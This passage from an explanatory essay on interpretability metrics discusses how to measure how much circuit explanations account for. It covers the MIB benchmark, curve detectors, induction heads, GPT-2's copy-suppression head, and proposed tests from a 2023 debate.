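Some tasks are so easy that small models already solve them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and features, reports the accuracy of four models on several tasks, including the name task, which uses sentences like the one about Mary and John.

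| Model | Names | Addition | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 95% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0% | 3% |

Accuracy on addition rises with model size, so researchers could place a circuit from Llama on that scale, though only roughly because the models come from different developers. They couldn't do this for the name task, on which the largest model does worst. The choice of task also affects comparisons with training curves. If the checkpoint at 1 percent in the invented example had a loss of 0.12 instead of 0.90, the circuit's compute equivalent would fall from 14 percent to less than 1 percent because the task was easier to learn, even though the circuit was no worse.

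Other abilities appear abruptly. Induction heads form during a short phase early in training, which shows up as a bump in the loss curve. Suppose the loss on an induction task is 2.5 nats until 2 percent of training and 0.2 nats from 3 percent onwards. Circuits with losses of 2.3 and 0.4 nats would then both have compute equivalents between 2 and 3 percent, even though the first barely does the task and the second does it well. Loss recovered is the better measure here because it separates the two.

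An earlier checkpoint can also reach the circuit's loss by a different mechanism. Before induction heads form, for example, a model can guess some repeated words from how often pairs of words occur together. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. To check for this, researchers can include prompts on which the simpler mechanism gives the wrong answer and compare which prompts the circuit and the checkpoint get wrong.

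Chance also affects which tasks small models can do. Researchers chose a task about completing Python documentation because a four-layer toy model could do it and a three-layer one couldn't, but they later found that three-layer models with MLP layers could do it too.

### Three components that researchers have explained

The 2023 debate about how much interpretability research explains relied on a few well-studied components. Some of the figures quoted for them are measurements, and others are estimates from forum discussions.

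| Component | Published measurements | Figures from forum discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Hand-written neurons respond much like the originals to drawn curves | About 50% of the loss, and under 10% of the "bits" |
| Induction heads | 35% of the loss for the standard hypothesis, up to 91% for looser ones | 10% to 20% of the loss for strict induction |
| Copy-suppression head | 77% of the effect on predictions, and 25% or 61% under stricter tests | 77% of the loss, and 30% to 40% for a more specific explanation |

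None of the three has a published task curve, so none of these figures is a measured compute equivalent.

### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* examines ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, and together they cover most orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how earlier layers build these neurons from lines and edges. They then made an artificial version with about 50,000 parameters, setting its weights by hand without copying the trained ones.

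The published comparison uses drawn curves. The artificial neurons respond to these approximately as the original neurons do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the main algorithm, but drawn curves leave out much of what makes photographs difficult. The artificial neurons handle colour and texture less well than the original neurons do.

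The figures for loss and bits come from Greenblatt's August 2023 comment, which bases the figure for bits on the diminishing returns in typical scaling laws. But, as with a single attention head, a general scaling law doesn't turn 50 percent into less than 10 percent when the component has only a small effect on the model's loss. The guess needs a separate assumption about how quickly curve detection itself improves. It would be right if InceptionV1's curve neurons reached half their final usefulness in much less than a tenth of training. Someone could test this by retraining the network and saving checkpoints.

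*Curve Detectors* also gives a figure of 55 percent, which is easy to confuse with the 50 percent. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that neuron's expected activation. The 55 percent therefore describes what the neuron responds to. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

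The ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features that help fill these gaps. Even a perfect explanation of the ten neurons would therefore not have explained everything the network does to detect curves.

### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies values from the positions that match best. In that account, an induction head's query and value each come directly from the token at their own position, and its key comes from a first-layer head that records the previous token.

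The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. The original model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads activations from unrelated text. They then scored each version of the hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered, first for the query, key and value separately and then for all three at once.

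| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current token, for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

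The claims in the version that recovers 91 percent are weaker because they don't specify what the four heads do. The researchers considered this version too vague and moved on to the last one, which recovers slightly less but describes the first layer in more detail.

In every row, the score for all three together is within two percentage points of the product of the separate scores (own calculation). For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. This pattern comes from one small model and may not hold in others, but it suggests how quickly errors can compound. If ten parts of a hypothesis each scored 95 percent and combined in the same way, the whole would score about 60 percent.

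In the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, a second participant said the guess of 10 to 20 percent seemed about right given their causal scrubbing results. The published figure for the standard account is 35 percent, but the two numbers describe different things. The guess was about replacing heads with code, and one participant expected much higher scores in small attention-only models than in big ones. The 35 percent comes from a small attention-only model, on tokens chosen to favour induction. Only the published figure can be checked, but it shouldn't be applied to large models.

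Researchers could make a task curve for this model with little compute by retraining two layers and saving checkpoints. If the induction heads formed abruptly, however, most of the hypotheses in the table might fall at nearly the same point in training.

### The copy-suppression head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one attention head in GPT-2 small, L10H7, does across ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

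To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, they removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the expected token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages. Measured by KL divergence, this changed the model's predictions 23 percent as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

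Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, described the 77 percent in the dialogue as a share of the loss. The paper gives separate figures for loss, which depend on how errors are counted. Copy suppression accounts for 82 percent of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45 percent when increases and decreases on individual tokens are counted without offsetting each other. The head makes the model's predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it makes them better, so many errors cancel in the net figure.

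The 77 percent is also less impressive because the same restrictions preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads in GPT-2 small. They preserve more of L10H7's effect than of any other head's, but part of its score comes from the test being easy for heads in general to score well on.

Another test, stricter about where the head attends, calculates its attention using only how strongly the model predicts each earlier token. It recovers 25 percent of the effect. McDougall and colleagues raised this to 61 percent by including related word forms, such as plurals, and by learning two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary. These adjustments total about 100,500 learned numbers, slightly more than the 98,304 in the head's own query and key matrices (own calculation), so some of the improvement could come from fitting them rather than from understanding the head better.

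Nanda's figure of 30 to 40 percent for a more specific explanation lies between these two results. One of the sceptics replied that 30 to 40 percent was not a complete explanation and that the standard might have to be closer to "many nines of reliability".

Narrow tasks are a poor way to judge this head. In the name task, the correct name has already appeared in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers its score. A circuit that wrongly leaves the head out can therefore do the task better than the full model, and a task curve would give it a compute equivalent above 100 percent. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by reporting both how well a circuit does the task and how closely it matches the full model's behavior.

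Ablation can also hide how much a component matters. When researchers remove the heads that supply the correct name, L10H7 and a similar head have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the damage. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the later heads' compensation to these two heads. The compensation lowers the loss after ablation, so the baseline for the percentage is too low.

### Tests on tasks that small models can't do

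The sceptics in the dialogue proposed tests that require more than a weak model's abilities. One was to add an explanation derived from a large model to a small model and see whether it closed 80 percent of the performance gap between the two models. Nanda suggested a version in which researchers choose a task that small models can't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and look for a circuit that keeps 80 percent of the large model's advantage.

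A related proposal used APPS, a set of programming problems. A participant put GPT-4's score on its interview-level problems at 50 percent and GPT-3.5's at 20 percent. An explanation that scored 40 percent would achieve 80 percent of GPT-4's score and twice GPT-3.5's, so it would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks.

The choice of comparison model matters as much as the 80 percent figure. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, 80 percent of Llama's accuracy on addition is 76 percent, far above Qwen's 30 percent but barely above Gemma's 74 percent. On the harder science questions, 80 percent of Llama's accuracy is 63 percent, compared with 58 percent for Qwen (own calculations). If Qwen were the smaller model, addition would be a reasonable choice for the test, but the science questions would show little.

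Programming is a much harder task, because one wrong token can ruin a solution. If an explanation introduced a fatal error once every 500 tokens on average, a third of otherwise correct 200-token programs would fail. Keeping 80 percent of them would require an error rate of about one in 900 tokens (own calculations). The participant who suggested APPS expected it to be difficult because many parts of the model contribute, the same reason that recovering 98 percent of the loss on web text is difficult.

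Nanda expected that a sufficiently large circuit would always reach 80 percent, so the interesting question was whether a small one could. Multiple-choice questions seemed more promising because large models are much better at them, but they also draw on factual knowledge that is probably spread over many MLP layers. Nanda agreed with a sceptic that even a small circuit isn't yet an explanation, since researchers still have to show what its heads do.

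### Tests on every component or random ones

Greenblatt's challenge to explain the components of GPT-2 medium well enough to match GPT-2 small avoids choosing a task.

The 2022 constants predict a difference of about 0.22 nats between the two models. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers, so if the errors simply added up, the explanation of each component could raise the loss by an average of only 0.0005 nats (own calculations). L10H7 in GPT-2 small is one of the best-explained heads in any language model, but if removing it raised the loss by 0.01 nats, an explanation that recovered 82 percent of this would still leave 0.0018 nats, more than three times that average.

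Researchers could also follow the proposal to score English explanations of randomly chosen autoencoder features. It allows a great deal of effort on each feature, and the explanations may refer to other components or to statistics of the training data. Random choice is important because the published examples are not typical. For example, McDougall and colleagues chose L10H7 after earlier work had singled it out for pushing against correct answers.

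Replacing a single random feature would hardly affect the loss, which is the same problem as with a single head. Researchers would do better to replace a large random sample of features together and convert the combined loss gap. They could repeat this with samples of different sizes to see how quickly the errors add up.

### Work since the dialogue

Later research covers parts of these tests. Paulo and Belrose came nearest to scoring random features when they tried to rewrite a layer of Pythia-160M, but a language model wrote their descriptions, and the proposal was for the best explanations that people could produce. The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers much more of its model, but doesn't replace anything with written descriptions.

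For narrow tasks, Mueller and colleagues made circuits easier to compare. They measure each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the network's connections, so no method can benefit from a convenient choice of size. Their scores use the same formula as loss recovered, but replace the loss with the model's preference for the correct answer. Their benchmark tests whether a method finds the right components, and a method can score well without anyone explaining what those components do. It includes tasks on which model size makes a large difference, so adding the smaller models' scores to the graphs would give a rough version of the task curve.

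In the invented example, researchers start with a circuit and find its compute equivalent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues do the reverse, setting a target loss and searching for the smallest circuit that reaches it. If they set the target to the loss of a checkpoint, such as the one halfway through training, the size of the circuit would show how much of the network is needed to match that checkpoint's loss.

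The result still depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In a comment on *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition argues against relying on simple ablations and favours searching for the most damaging ones, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. An unrestricted search could break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's team makes it choose one set of parts to ablate for a whole batch of texts. A task curve could show the circuit's loss under both kinds of ablation, and a large gap between the two losses would mean that the circuit depends on parts it leaves out.
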